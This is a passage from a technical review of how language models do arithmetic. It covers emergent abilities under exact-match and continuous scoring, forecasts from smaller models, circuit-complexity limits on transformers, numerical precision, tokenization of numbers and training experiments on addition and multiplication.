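Measuring numerical error is another way to look for progress that exact match misses. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Basic Arithmetic Properties in the Space of Language Model Prompts*, Krubiński measured accuracy, mean absolute error and correlation with the right answers for five OPT models with 2.7 to 66 billion parameters. Each test used 2,000 problems, with three solved examples per prompt and no written working.

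Exact-match scoring shows almost none of the improvement with model size on sums of three two-digit numbers. The 66-billion-parameter model got only 4.45% exactly right, but its average error was 18.6, compared with 32.1 for the 2.7-billion-parameter model. Answering 149 to every question would give an average error of about 41, so even the smallest model had learned a little about the size of the total, and the largest had learned a good deal more. The correlation between the largest model's answers and the correct ones was 0.87.

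Correlation is a lenient measure, since a model whose every answer was 100 too high would score a perfect 1. The individual answers Krubiński lists are also less orderly than the averages. For 318 + 491 = 809, the 66-billion-parameter model gave 769, which is within 5% but has two wrong digits. For 265 + 572 = 837, it gave 872, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model came closer with 854.

The study also includes a 175-billion-parameter GPT model, which got about 99% of the additions right and about 70% of the two-digit multiplications. This model comes from another family, with different training and a different way of splitting numbers into tokens, so its results don't show that shrinking errors turn into exact answers at this size. There is also no formula for converting an average error into exact accuracy.

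The GPT results allow a rough check on p^L. The model was right on 99% of the answers it wrote as one token, so the formula predicts 98% for two-token answers. The actual figure was 77%. Two-token answers include most of the products, which are harder, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to error in the formula. Still, answer length alone predicts accuracy poorly when the operations differ.

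Krubiński found one jump in accuracy between neighbouring model sizes. When brackets enclosed the first two of three numbers to be added, LLaMA 7B got 3.8% right and LLaMA 13B got 35.9%. But Llama 2 7B, a later model the same size as the first, got 34.6%. A forecast based on parameter count alone would not have predicted the improvement from LLaMA 7B to Llama 2 7B.

### Thresholds that remain under smoother measures

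In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found some jumps that remain under a continuous measure, so scoring is not the whole explanation. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested copies saved at many points during training. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, whatever the size of the model. Those four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are sets of multiple-choice exam questions in English and Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

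Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on the exam questions with two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The threshold remained under both measures. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue convincingly that this reflected no knowledge of the subject. With four options, a model that has learned nothing about the questions averages 1.5 if it always puts all its confidence in A, but 0.75 if it gives each option 25%.

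This is a serious counterexample to the general claim that continuous measures remove emergence, but it is much weaker evidence about arithmetic. Du and colleagues used continuous measures only on multiple-choice exams, where a model may have to choose the right answer over three tempting wrong ones. On GSM8K, the one test in their study that requires calculation throughout, they used exact match alone.

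Wu and Lo applied continuous measures to a multiple-choice version of the BIG-bench arithmetic test, using 56 models from many open families. When they measured the probability of the right answer relative to the other listed options, performance still jumped once training compute passed about 6 × 10^22 operations. The jump became a gradual rise when they used the raw probability of the right answer instead. Raw probability can rise because a model has learned that a number should come next, even if it doesn't favor the right one, and in these tests it followed accuracy less closely than the relative measure did.

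Some of the other evidence for persistent jumps also uses strict measures. Berti and colleagues list tasks, including modified arithmetic and French-to-English translation, where scores with partial credit also jumped. The translation result relies on BLEU, which is based on matching runs of words. Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that BLEU can change sharply when the error rate per token changes only slightly.

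The sudden gain in an experiment by Gu and others, which Berti and colleagues summarise, is harder to attribute to the scoring rule. Gu and others trained models on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies. Models below a critical size memorised almost none of the biographies, even when each fact had appeared thousands of times. Larger models learned them, and the change also showed up in the loss. The proposed explanation is that a small model uses its limited capacity for whatever reduces its average loss most, so models learn rare material only when they have capacity to spare.

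Sums are also rare in web text, so the loss on them might drop abruptly in the same way. If so, the first step of the argument from smooth loss would fail. Memorising thousands of separate facts is quite different from learning one rule for addition, but Gu and others reported a similar transition for calculating slopes. Larger models can learn rarer material, which would also explain why thresholds depend so much on the training data.

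### Forecasts from smaller models

Schaeffer and colleagues describe their results as confirmed predictions. They predicted how existing models would score under a different scoring rule or with more problems. They didn't forecast the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy from the smaller models' results, which would have been a much harder test. A smooth curve drawn through all the results helps with forecasting only if the smaller models' results determine where the larger models' results will fall.

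GPT-3's published figures show that its accuracy on three-digit addition might have been forecast from smaller models. Berti and colleagues give an accuracy of about 1% for the model with some 6 billion parameters. Assuming this is the 6.7-billion model, we can fit the formula to that point and the 8% accuracy at 13 billion. The fitted formula predicts 79% at 175 billion, and the actual accuracy was 80%. This agreement is partly luck. The forecast would have been 87% if the smaller model's accuracy had been 0.5%, and 64% if it had been 2%. The calculation was also made in hindsight and covers only one task. But it suggests that precise measurements of very low accuracies could be very useful for forecasting.

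#### Very large samples of attempts

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a method called PassUntil on such measurements. It samples answers to a question until one or two are correct, then divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. With up to 100,000 attempts per question, it can detect success rates of around one in 100,000. The researchers fitted the results with essentially the same formula as Schaeffer and colleagues, in which the logarithm of −log(accuracy) is a linear function of the logarithm of model size.

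They trained two series of models, made forecasts from those with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and compared the forecasts with the results of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. The tasks were writing short computer programs (HumanEval), answering questions about dates, and guessing films from emoji. The table compares forecasts from a single curve fitted to the average success rate with forecasts made separately for each question, which also used the loss on the hardest questions.

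| Task | Actual accuracy at 2.4 billion | One curve for the whole test | Question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji films | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Forecasting question by question helped on three of the four, as expected if easy and hard questions improve at different rates. The forecast on the first line was the most accurate, while the one for emoji films was 19% too high. The 2.4-billion-parameter model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for the forecast, with about 2.6 times the training compute. Hu and colleagues didn't test arithmetic. Their method should suit it well, because a sum has one right answer that a model will rarely hit by chance, but forecasts of accuracies below 6% don't show whether the method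 works near 99%.

They also found that on five of eight tests where models had to work out an unusual rule from examples, success grew faster than the formula allows, which they call accelerated emergence. They fitted a more flexible curve to these results afterwards, but acknowledge that they can't yet predict the acceleration. Their mathematics rules out one popular explanation, that success accelerates because tasks have many steps. If each step improves at its own steady rate, models soon master the easy steps, and growth then slows because the slowest step limits overall success. By the same reasoning, if one part of a long addition improves more slowly than the rest, a forecast based on early gains will be too optimistic.

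#### Fine-tuned smaller models

When small models show no ability at all, even a very large sample may reveal no trend to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, addressed this by fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on the task. A fine-tuned model begins to improve at a higher loss than one that sees only a few examples in its prompt, and more fine-tuning data makes the improvement start earlier. They fine-tuned models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the points where improvement began, and extended it back to the few examples in a prompt to estimate the loss at which a model without fine-tuning will start to do better than chance.

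On GSM8K and three other tests, the estimates were within 0.1 of the true loss. In the best cases, the threshold could be located using models with a quarter of the training compute needed to reach it. If developers increase model size and training text in equal proportion, four times the compute doubles the model's size. A doubling gives developers useful warning, but it is far smaller than the gap between the two largest GPT-3 models.

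GSM8K is closer to arithmetic than tasks involving programs or emoji, though a model can fail its word problems by misreading the question as well as by miscalculating. A larger limitation is that Snell and colleagues forecast where improvement starts, and deliberately did not forecast how accuracy rises from there. Knowing the loss at which a model first beats chance is little help to an accountant who needs to know when it will get 99.9% of sums right. Snell and colleagues also tested the method on thresholds that larger models had already crossed.

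#### Loss as a guide to accuracy

Du and colleagues' results suggest a simpler approach: forecast the loss, then read the accuracy off a curve. This would work well within their own models, because models of different sizes with the same loss performed alike, but it requires knowing the curve already. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all stayed close to guessing on the exams and word problems. No one could have predicted from those scores that improvement begins at a loss of 2.2. Du and colleagues accept this, and define emergent abilities as ones that can't be predicted by extrapolating from models with higher loss. Their only test devoted to calculation was GSM8K, and they made no forecast beyond the models they had trained.

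The figure of 2.2 doesn't apply to other model families, because loss depends on the text and on how a model splits it into tokens. Even within one family, models with equal loss can differ in ability. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and others, who continued training Llama 2 7B on text in a new language, with either no English or 20% English mixed in. The two versions reached almost the same loss on the new language. But the version trained without English lost nearly all its ability to infer a task from examples, including finding the largest, smallest or middle number in a list, while the other kept over 94% of that ability.

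#### Easy and hard questions separately

Of these forecasts, only Wu and Lo's concerns a test of plain arithmetic. They sorted the questions by difficulty and found that, as training compute grew, scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again, while scores on hard questions fell before they rose. These opposite trends cancelled out, so the average stayed flat until both groups were improving. One possible reason for the early decline is that a somewhat better model is more likely to choose a plausible wrong option. However, the declines disappeared for arithmetic when Wu and Lo used raw probabilities, so they may result more from the multiple-choice comparison than from calculation itself.

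Wu and Lo tried to forecast the jump by fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold. They then averaged the curves and converted the result to accuracy. On arithmetic, this captured the acceleration beyond the threshold better than a standard S-shaped curve did. But they chose the threshold after seeing the full results, and chose the type of curve knowing that performance would turn upwards. A simpler version of their method did worse on arithmetic than the standard curve. Picking the right total from a list is also easier than producing it, because a model can often eliminate the other options with a rough estimate.

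### Chance in training

Even a formula that perfectly predicts the average accuracy of models at a given size may not predict the accuracy of the next model trained. One source of variation is the seed, a number that determines a model's random starting parameter values and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many small models on addition, changing only the seed between models of the same size, then tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. Some seeds gave a smooth curve as size increased, and others gave a sudden jump.

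Berti and colleagues report that the researchers trained 200 to 250 models at each size. The share of successful models rose smoothly with size, as did the successful models' average accuracy. Suppose the share rises from 30% at one size to 60% at the next. A developer who trains one model at each size would have a 42% chance of seeing a jump, a 46% chance of seeing little change and a 12% chance of seeing a collapse, all from the same gradual trend.

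This evidence concerns arithmetic directly, but it covers only model sizes the researchers had already trained and includes no forecast for a larger one. The models were also small, wrote their answers starting with the units digit, and had markers to help them line up the digits. It is uncertain whether random seeds matter as much for a commercial model. In a related experiment with two Qwen models, the researchers reset only the last layers before further training and again found that results fell into separate groups, this time on MMLU and even with a continuous measure. If large models vary like this, a developer could forecast the chance of success but not the outcome of the one run it can afford.

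Averaging can also hide jumps. Berti and colleagues cite an analysis by Sun and Wang of thousands of models on public leaderboards, which found only gradual curves on twelve tests, including GSM8K. But if each model family improves suddenly at a different size, the average will still look gradual.

### The faster fall in loss during 2026

Forecasts based on loss also require predicting the loss itself, which became harder in 2026. In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of how well its successive models predict a fixed body of the company's own code. From these figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the evaluation organisation METR, calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

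Extending the old trend would have overestimated the newest models' loss and probably underestimated the improvement in whatever depends on it. This doesn't refute scaling laws for models that share a training recipe, since OpenAI's successive models differ in more than size. The loss was also measured on code, so we can't infer from it how fast the loss on sums fell.

If loss starts to fall faster, a forecast tied to a level of loss holds up better than one tied to a date or a parameter count, because models still pass through that level, only sooner. Exact accuracy is still very sensitive to errors in the forecast loss. A model gives the right answer about half the time when its loss over the whole answer is 0.7, and about nine times in ten when that loss is 0.1.

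## What theory says a model of fixed size can compute

A curve fitted to smaller models can't show whether some arithmetic problems are too long for a given model ever to get right. Theoretical computer scientists study this by asking what a model could compute with the best possible parameters, whether or not training would find them. They have proved that models of certain kinds would have to be impossibly large to multiply long numbers or add up long lists of them, but adding two numbers is much easier.

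### A fixed number of layers for every token

GPT, Llama and most other large language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to each position, and a small network then processes the result. The model runs through the whole stack once for each token it writes, so a 32-layer model uses the same 32 layers to answer 4 + 5 as it does to write the first digit of a 40-digit total.

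Long addition, by contrast, takes more steps as the numbers get longer. In 457 + 545 = 1002, the units add up to 12 and produce a carry. The tens and hundreds each add up to 9, so the carry passes through every column and becomes the 1 at the front of the answer. If the second number were 542, there would be no carry and the answer would be 999.

A transformer can, in principle, add long numbers in one pass. The common claim that it would run out of layers before the carry reached the left-hand end is wrong, because carries don't have to be worked out one after another.

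### Finding all the carries at once

Carry-lookahead, a method that chip designers have long used, avoids the wait. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more always produces a carry, and one that adds up to 8 or less never does, since an incoming carry can only raise it to 9. A column that adds up to exactly 9 produces a carry only if it receives one from the right. Whether a column produces a carry therefore depends on the first total that isn't 9, starting at that column and moving right. There is a carry if that total is 10 or more, but not if it is 8 or less or if all the totals are 9.

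The column totals in 457 + 545 are 9, 9 and 12. Reading right from the hundreds column, we skip the two 9s and reach 12, so the hundreds column produces a carry. In 447 + 545 the totals are 9, 8 and 12. We skip the 9 and stop at the 8, so the hundreds column produces no carry and the answer, 992, has only three digits.

All the carries can be computed at the same time, because the rule uses only the column totals and never another column's carry. One more step adds each carry to the column on its left and keeps the last digit. Longer numbers need more total work but no more consecutive steps, if a single step can examine any number of columns. Hardware adders fall short of this ideal because gates on a chip take only a few inputs each, but lookahead still cuts the delay of a standard 16-bit adder from 31 gate delays to 8. Attention is closer to the ideal, since one layer can draw on all earlier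 positions.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, showed how a transformer could carry out this method. In their construction for adding two numbers, attention first copies all the digits to the position where the model will write its next token. A network at that position then works out every column's total, carry and final digit, and a last stage picks out the digit that comes next. One of the paper's formulas for the carry mistakenly lets a carry pass through a column that adds up to 8, but the error is easy to correct and doesn't affect the result.

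### Where addition and multiplication fall

Circuit complexity, the branch of theory behind these results, describes a calculation as a circuit, or network of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class AC0 contains the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. These circuits use NOT gates, along with AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows threshold gates, which check whether a count or weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value.

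Kayal and Hegde (2015), in *Topics in Complexity Theory*, a set of lecture notes, go through the basic operations of arithmetic:

| Task | In AC0 | In TC0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two n-digit numbers | yes | yes |
| Adding n numbers of n digits | no | yes |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | no | yes |
| Multiplying n numbers of n digits | no | yes |

The first two rows differ in the ability to count. The sum of many binary numbers ends in 1 exactly when an odd number of them end in 1. AC0 circuits can't determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s, because at any fixed depth they would need exponentially many gates, but circuits with threshold gates can do it easily.

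Multiplying two numbers also involves counting, as a decimal version of Kayal and Hegde's argument shows. Putting a zero between neighbouring digits of the string 1, 0, 1 gives 10001. Multiplying this by 10101 gives 101020101, whose middle pair of digits, 02, is the number of 1s in the original string. Anything that can multiply long numbers can therefore count the 1s in a long string, which AC0 circuits cannot do.

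Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can't solve any problem outside TC0 in a single pass if the number of bits in each internal value grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They attribute this limit to the transformer's design, which is fast to train because it does many computations in parallel and few in sequence. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond what is practical, so storing more digits inside the model would not remove it. The limit is still a standard starting point for newer work, such as *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026).

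All four tasks in the table are inside TC0, so the limit doesn't rule out any of them. But if TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps, then no such transformer can decide in one pass whether an arbitrarily long set of if-then rules is consistent. The limit doesn't prove that transformers can do every task inside TC0. Proving that they can do arithmetic takes a construction like the one for carries.

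### How precision changes the size a model needs

Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each value in a model. Developers often lower it to save memory, without changing the number of parameters. Feng and colleagues compared two idealised cases. In the low-precision case, meant to represent formats such as 4-bit and 8-bit integers, the number of bits is a small constant however long the input is. In the standard-precision case, meant to represent 32-bit numbers, it grows with the logarithm of the input length.

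The theorems keep the number of layers fixed and ask how wide each layer must be, meaning how many values it holds for each token. Here n is the number of digits in each number:

| Task | Low precision | Standard precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | a width proportional to n² is enough | a constant width is enough |
| Adding k numbers | the width must grow faster than any polynomial in n and k | a constant width is enough |
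| Multiplying two numbers | the width must grow faster than any polynomial in n | a width proportional to n² is enough |

A polynomial here is a formula such as n² or 5n³. The entries that say "is enough" come from particular constructions, so a narrower model might also work. A model's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width, because its main weight matrices have as many rows and columns as the layer is wide. Under the construction for multiplication, doubling the number of digits could mean 16 times as many parameters.

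The impossibility results rest on an earlier proof by Li and others that low-precision transformers of fixed depth and polynomial size can't compute anything outside AC0. Feng and colleagues show that if such a model could add many numbers, it could also take a majority vote, which is outside AC0. For example, adding 7 to the sum of five digits, each 0 or 1, gives a two-digit total only if at least three of them are 1.

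With standard precision, a single internal value can hold a count that grows with the input. Adding 100 numbers can produce column totals of up to 900, so carries can be much larger than 1. The construction therefore groups neighbouring columns, making each group wide enough that its overflow affects only the next one. The remaining carries are 0 or 1, so the lookahead rule applies again. Multiplication works the same way once the model has multiplied every pair of digits, which is why it needs more width. At low precision, a value can't hold a large enough count. Adding two numbers avoids this problem because no column total exceeds 18 before carries.

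These cases match real hardware only loosely. A 32-bit number has 32 bits however long the input is, so strictly it belongs with the low-precision case, and the impossibility results would apply to it for long enough inputs. Feng and colleagues argue, reasonably, that 32 bits is ample for the hundreds of thousands of tokens that current models accept, but this makes the division between low and standard precision a judgement about which idealisation fits which format. In their survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) describe the same difficulty and note that with a constant number of bits, attention spread evenly over a long enough text would round down to zero.

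### What happened when they lowered the precision

Feng and colleagues trained small transformers with three or five layers, using either 32-bit numbers or a 16-bit format called bfloat16. They trained each model on about 51 million examples and reported the best of three runs. On sums of two 8-digit decimal numbers, the 32-bit models got 99.4% exactly right and the 16-bit ones 99.0%. At 32 digits, the figures were 99.2% and 94.1%. The difference was larger on harder tasks. When the models added three binary numbers, 16-bit accuracy fell sharply between 7 and 10 digits while 32-bit accuracy stayed high. In decimal multiplication, 16-bit accuracy dropped markedly at 3 digits with three layers and at 4 digits with five.

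The pattern agrees with the theory, but adding three numbers doesn't really test it. The theorem is about lists that can grow without limit, whereas a list of three numbers can be reduced to two in one parallel step. For example, the column totals of 44055 + 18754 + 905 are 5, 12, 16, 10 and 14. Their last digits form 52604, the carries moved one place left form 11110, and these two numbers add up to the answer, 63714. A low-precision model of reasonable width could therefore add three numbers of any length, so the 16-bit models must have failed for another reason, such as greater difficulty in training.

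The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, telling it to give results without intermediate steps. Reducing it from bfloat16 to 4-bit integers lowered accuracy on every task, by nearly 20% on longer sums of three numbers. Further training of the 4-bit version did not always restore the original accuracy. This is useful evidence that two copies of a model with the same parameter count can calculate with different accuracy. It is a weaker test of the theorems, because the baseline here, bfloat16, was the low-precision format in the first experiment. The 4-bit method also compresses the model's stored weights, while the proofs assume limited precision for every value the model computes along the way.

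Precision may also interact with size. Feng and colleagues cite Kumar and others, who found that training at low precision acts like reducing the number of parameters, and Ouyang and others, who found that larger models degrade less when compressed after training. A comparison between sizes could therefore give a different result if all the models ran at 4 bits.

### Why written working helps in principle

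Merrill and Sabharwal's limit applies to a single pass through the layers. It no longer holds once a model can read what it has already written, because each new token starts another pass with the earlier results as input. A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens of working has gone through 3,200 layers before it starts its answer. Strobl and colleagues write that such intermediate steps "vastly increase the model's power".

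Writing out the steps lets a model add digit by digit from right to left, as in long addition, instead of doing one wide parallel calculation. A model of fixed size could in principle keep adding this way for as long as it could find the right digits and had room to write.

A model can also avoid the low-precision limits by writing out its intermediate steps. Instead of adding 44055, 18754 and 905 at once, it can add the first two, write down 62809, and then add 905. Each step adds only two numbers, however long the list is, and a low-precision model can do that.

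A model that answers directly gets some of the same help, since it can read the digits it has already written when it chooses the next one. It has no earlier digits to read when it chooses the first, even though the first digit of a sum like 457 + 545 depends on every column.

### Why this doesn't settle accuracy

The theorems show that suitable parameters exist but don't guarantee that training will find them. Strobl and colleagues describe the ability to represent a solution as a prerequisite for learning it, and transformers have failed to learn multiplication that they could represent. The constructions also give the model a lot of help. In the construction for adding many numbers, each digit is labelled with the number it belongs to and its position counting from the units digit, and the labels depend on how many numbers there are. An ordinary language model has to work out place values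 from the text.

Transformers can fail to learn a task that theory says they can compute, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The construction for adding many numbers could do this by summing the string's digits, since the last binary digit of the sum is the answer. But Strobl and colleagues report that transformers failed to learn the task on strings of only 2 to 50 symbols.

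The theorems also have little bearing on numbers of ordinary length. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their limits apply only to large enough inputs, and so do the low-precision results. For example, n raised to the power log₂ n eventually outgrows every polynomial, but at n = 20 it is about 420,000, well below n⁵, which is 3.2 million. A low-precision model could therefore multiply 20-digit numbers perfectly without contradicting any theorem. A "constant" width could also be larger than that of any model in use.

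Feng and colleagues' reference results for two commercial models show how much the theory leaves unresolved. OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, though the names suggest that GPT-4o mini is the smaller one.

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two 7-digit numbers | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Adding two 13-digit numbers | 93.3% | 44.0% |
| Adding three 7-digit numbers | 69.2% | 9.1% |
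| Multiplying two 3-digit numbers | 76.6% | 44.7% |
| Multiplying two 4-digit numbers | 21.5% | 7.6% |
| Multiplying two 5-digit numbers | 4.1% | 0.7% |

Adding two numbers was easier than adding three of the same length, as expected from the theory. But a transformer of constant width can add two numbers of any length at standard precision, so the theory doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini got more than half of the 13-digit sums wrong. It also doesn't explain why one more digit in each number cut GPT-4o's multiplication accuracy from 76.6% to 21.5%.

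## Training experiments that change something other than size

Training may explain much of the gap between the arithmetic a transformer could do in theory and what language models get right in practice. Researchers have tested this by training small models on almost only arithmetic, or by training general models further on it, while varying the data, the way numbers are written or the design of the network. Some models with a few million parameters add almost perfectly after such training, though often only on numbers like those they were trained on.

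### Reversed answers and worked examples

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee and colleagues trained NanoGPT, a GPT-style model with 10.6 million parameters, from scratch to add numbers of up to three digits. The largest GPT-3 has about 16,500 times as many parameters. When the training examples gave answers in the usual order, as in 128 + 367 = 495, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85%, even with 10,000 examples. When the examples gave the answer backwards, as 594, the same model reached almost 100%, because each digit then depends on a single column and the carry into it.

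Other training examples included written working, in either a brief or a detailed version. The brief version gave the digit and carry for each column, while the detailed version gave every step.

| Format of the training examples | Examples needed for 100% accuracy | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| Usual order | not reached | 13 |
| Reversed answer | more than 4,000 | 15 |
| Brief working | 2,000 | 64 |
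| Detailed working | 1,000 | 281 |

Detailed working needed the fewest examples but the most text, about 281,000 tokens in all, compared with somewhat over 60,000 for reversed answers.

With reversed answers, accuracy jumped somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 training examples rather than rising steadily as the researchers added data, although the model's size stayed the same. This matters for the debate about emergent abilities because larger models in some families also train on more text, so a jump caused by the extra data could look like an effect of size.

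Exact-match scoring may have made the jump steeper, but the researchers offer a further explanation. In a table of sums, every entry is its row number plus its column number, so a fairly small set of entries determines all the others. Such a table is a rank-2 matrix, and a standard algorithm for filling in its missing entries also goes abruptly from failure to success as it receives more known entries. On sums of two-digit numbers, the algorithm and NanoGPT both made this transition at about 1,500 examples.

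However, NanoGPT must have learned more than how to fill in a table. When the researchers removed 500 numbers from the training data, about half of those available, the model trained on reversed answers still added them almost perfectly, whereas the table-filling algorithm can't recover a row with no entries. The model still depended on having seen each digit in each position. When trained with no 5s in the units column, it correctly answered only 66% of sums with a 5 there.

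The model also failed on numbers longer than those in its training data, and even on a length missing from the middle of the training range. A score of 100% on three-digit sums is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a general method of addition.

### How numbers are split into tokens

The way a model splits numbers into tokens affects how much it has to learn. If each digit is its own token, the model has to learn the sums of 100 pairs of tokens. Three-digit tokens form a million possible pairs, and each pair appears far less often in the same amount of data.

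Zhou and colleagues tested this with their five sizes of Pythia. They wrote numbers in base 10, base 100 or base 1000, equivalent to using tokens of one, two or three digits, and trained on about 8,000 to 524,000 examples. When they trained the models from scratch, base 10 needed less data at every size, and its advantage did not shrink in the larger models. When they started from models pretrained on text, the three bases gave similar results on addition. Pythia's own tokens often contain several digits, so pretraining had probably helped the models use the larger bases.

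In these experiments, adding parameters did little to improve multiplication. Exact-match accuracy was so low that the researchers used more lenient measures. The models also failed on longer sums. In one test of 5,000 additions, each with at least one number longer than any in training, a 1.4-billion-parameter model got none right. Some models ignored the extra digits. Given 83186863480 + 3, one dropped the final 0 and answered 8318686351, which is 8318686348 + 3.

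This study's bases group digits from the right, so each token covers the same columns in both numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the left, splitting 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, and 3529456 into 352, 945 and 6. The sum, 11831536, has an extra digit and splits into 118, 315 and 36, so its tokens cover different columns from those of the numbers being added.

In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) added commas to numbers, as in 8,302,080, so that the digits were grouped into tokens from the right instead of the left. On 90 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well. Separators that kept the left-to-right grouping didn't help, so the gains didn't come merely from having more tokens to process.

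A larger test of GPT-3.5 traced its errors to the way digits are grouped into tokens. With the usual grouping, it got only 8.25% of sums right when the answer had more digits than either number being added. Nearly all the wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, so they were within 1% of the correct total. Bie and colleagues later linked some newer models' errors to tokenization too.

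The effect of grouping was smaller in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, and larger again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse presume that GPT-4 is the largest of the three and suggest that larger models are better at overcoming awkward tokens. That is plausible, but the models probably also differ in training.

GPT-3.5 could also recover most of the lost accuracy by repeating the problem with commas before answering. The model could evidently convert one grouping into the other, but it didn't when it answered directly.

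### Marking each digit's place

Even with one token per digit, a transformer must identify which digits belong in the same column. It relies on position embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode each token's position. A simple scheme counts from the start of the text, so the units digits in 4237 + 5487 have positions 4 and 9. These positions change with longer numbers, and the model has to match up the columns again.

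McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, marked each digit's position with what they called Abacus embeddings, which restart the count at each number. They also wrote every number backwards, so units digits share one position, tens digits the next, and so on. During training, the count began at a random point between 1 and 100, which taught the models to use high positions even though no training number had more than 20 digits.

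The researchers trained each addition model on 20 million examples, using one graphics card for a day. On sums beyond the training range, with numbers of up to 100 digits, a standard design with Abacus embeddings got 92.9% exactly right. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when they fed the original problem into every layer and ran some of the layers more than once. Models of this kind were at least 95% accurate on 120-digit sums, six times the longest length in training.

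The most accurate 16-layer design ran eight layers twice. It had 64 million parameters, yet it made half as many errors on the longer sums as a model with 16 different layers and 122 million parameters. Both ran each token through the same number of layers, so reusing layers helped more here than having more parameters.

This is much stronger evidence of a general method than a high score on familiar lengths. But the models worked only with arithmetic and related tasks such as sorting. A chatbot would need single-digit tokens and software to reverse its numbers. McLeish and colleagues also did not test whether the embeddings would keep their advantage in a model that handles ordinary language as well.

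### Why multiplication is harder to learn

Multiplication combines many more digits in each column than the addition of two numbers, which combines only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. For example, to find the thousands digit of 8331 × 5015, one adds four products, 1 × 5, 3 × 0, 3 × 1 and 8 × 5, to get 48. The hundreds column contributes a carry of 1, making 49, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 4. The carry from the hundreds column depends on six other products, so 10 of the 16 pairs of digits can affect this one digit of the answer.

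In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) call these connections between distant digits long-range dependencies. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with all numbers written backwards. The model got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the products, and a 12-layer model did no better.

If each of the eight digits had an independent 81% chance of being right, about 19% of the products would be correct. The actual figure was much lower, partly because the mistakes clustered in the middle of the answer. The models soon learned the last two digits and the first, and eventually the hundreds digit, but they never learned the four in between, where the most digit-by-digit products overlap.

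The researchers then trained the two-layer model to predict not only the next digit but also the running sum for that digit's column, such as the 49 in the example above. Accuracy rose to 99%. A second method started with full written working in the training examples and removed a little more at each stage, until the model answered directly with 100% accuracy.

These results show that two layers are enough for four-digit multiplication and that ordinary training failed to find a solution the model could represent. The remedy is less general, because someone had to know the steps of long multiplication to supply the running sums, and ordinary text seldom includes those sums.

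The claim that scaling doesn't help is weaker, because it rests mainly on comparing two small models trained on the same limited data. The 80,800 examples cover about 0.1% of all products of two four-digit numbers. Bai and colleagues themselves cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% on the task. McLeish and colleagues achieved near-perfect accuracy on products of numbers with up to 15 digits, all within the training range, without using running sums. They used reusable layers, Abacus embeddings and far more training, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

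Zichao Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that long-range dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line and processing them with a transformer, and aren't inherent in multiplication. Wei arranged binary numbers on a grid and trained a 321-parameter network to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network was correct on every test, including numbers of 4,096 bits (more than 1,200 decimal digits). Small transformers given the same grid failed on numbers longer than those in training.

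This shows that exact calculation needs very few parameters, but the network had a lot of help. The grid already contained the product of every pair of digits, so the network only had to move those products into the right columns and handle the carries. It learned these operations from correct examples of each step, and it took more steps on longer numbers. Wei's result shows that a suitable layout can remove the long-range dependencies that a language model still has to deal with when it reads numbers as text.

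### Small specialists against larger models

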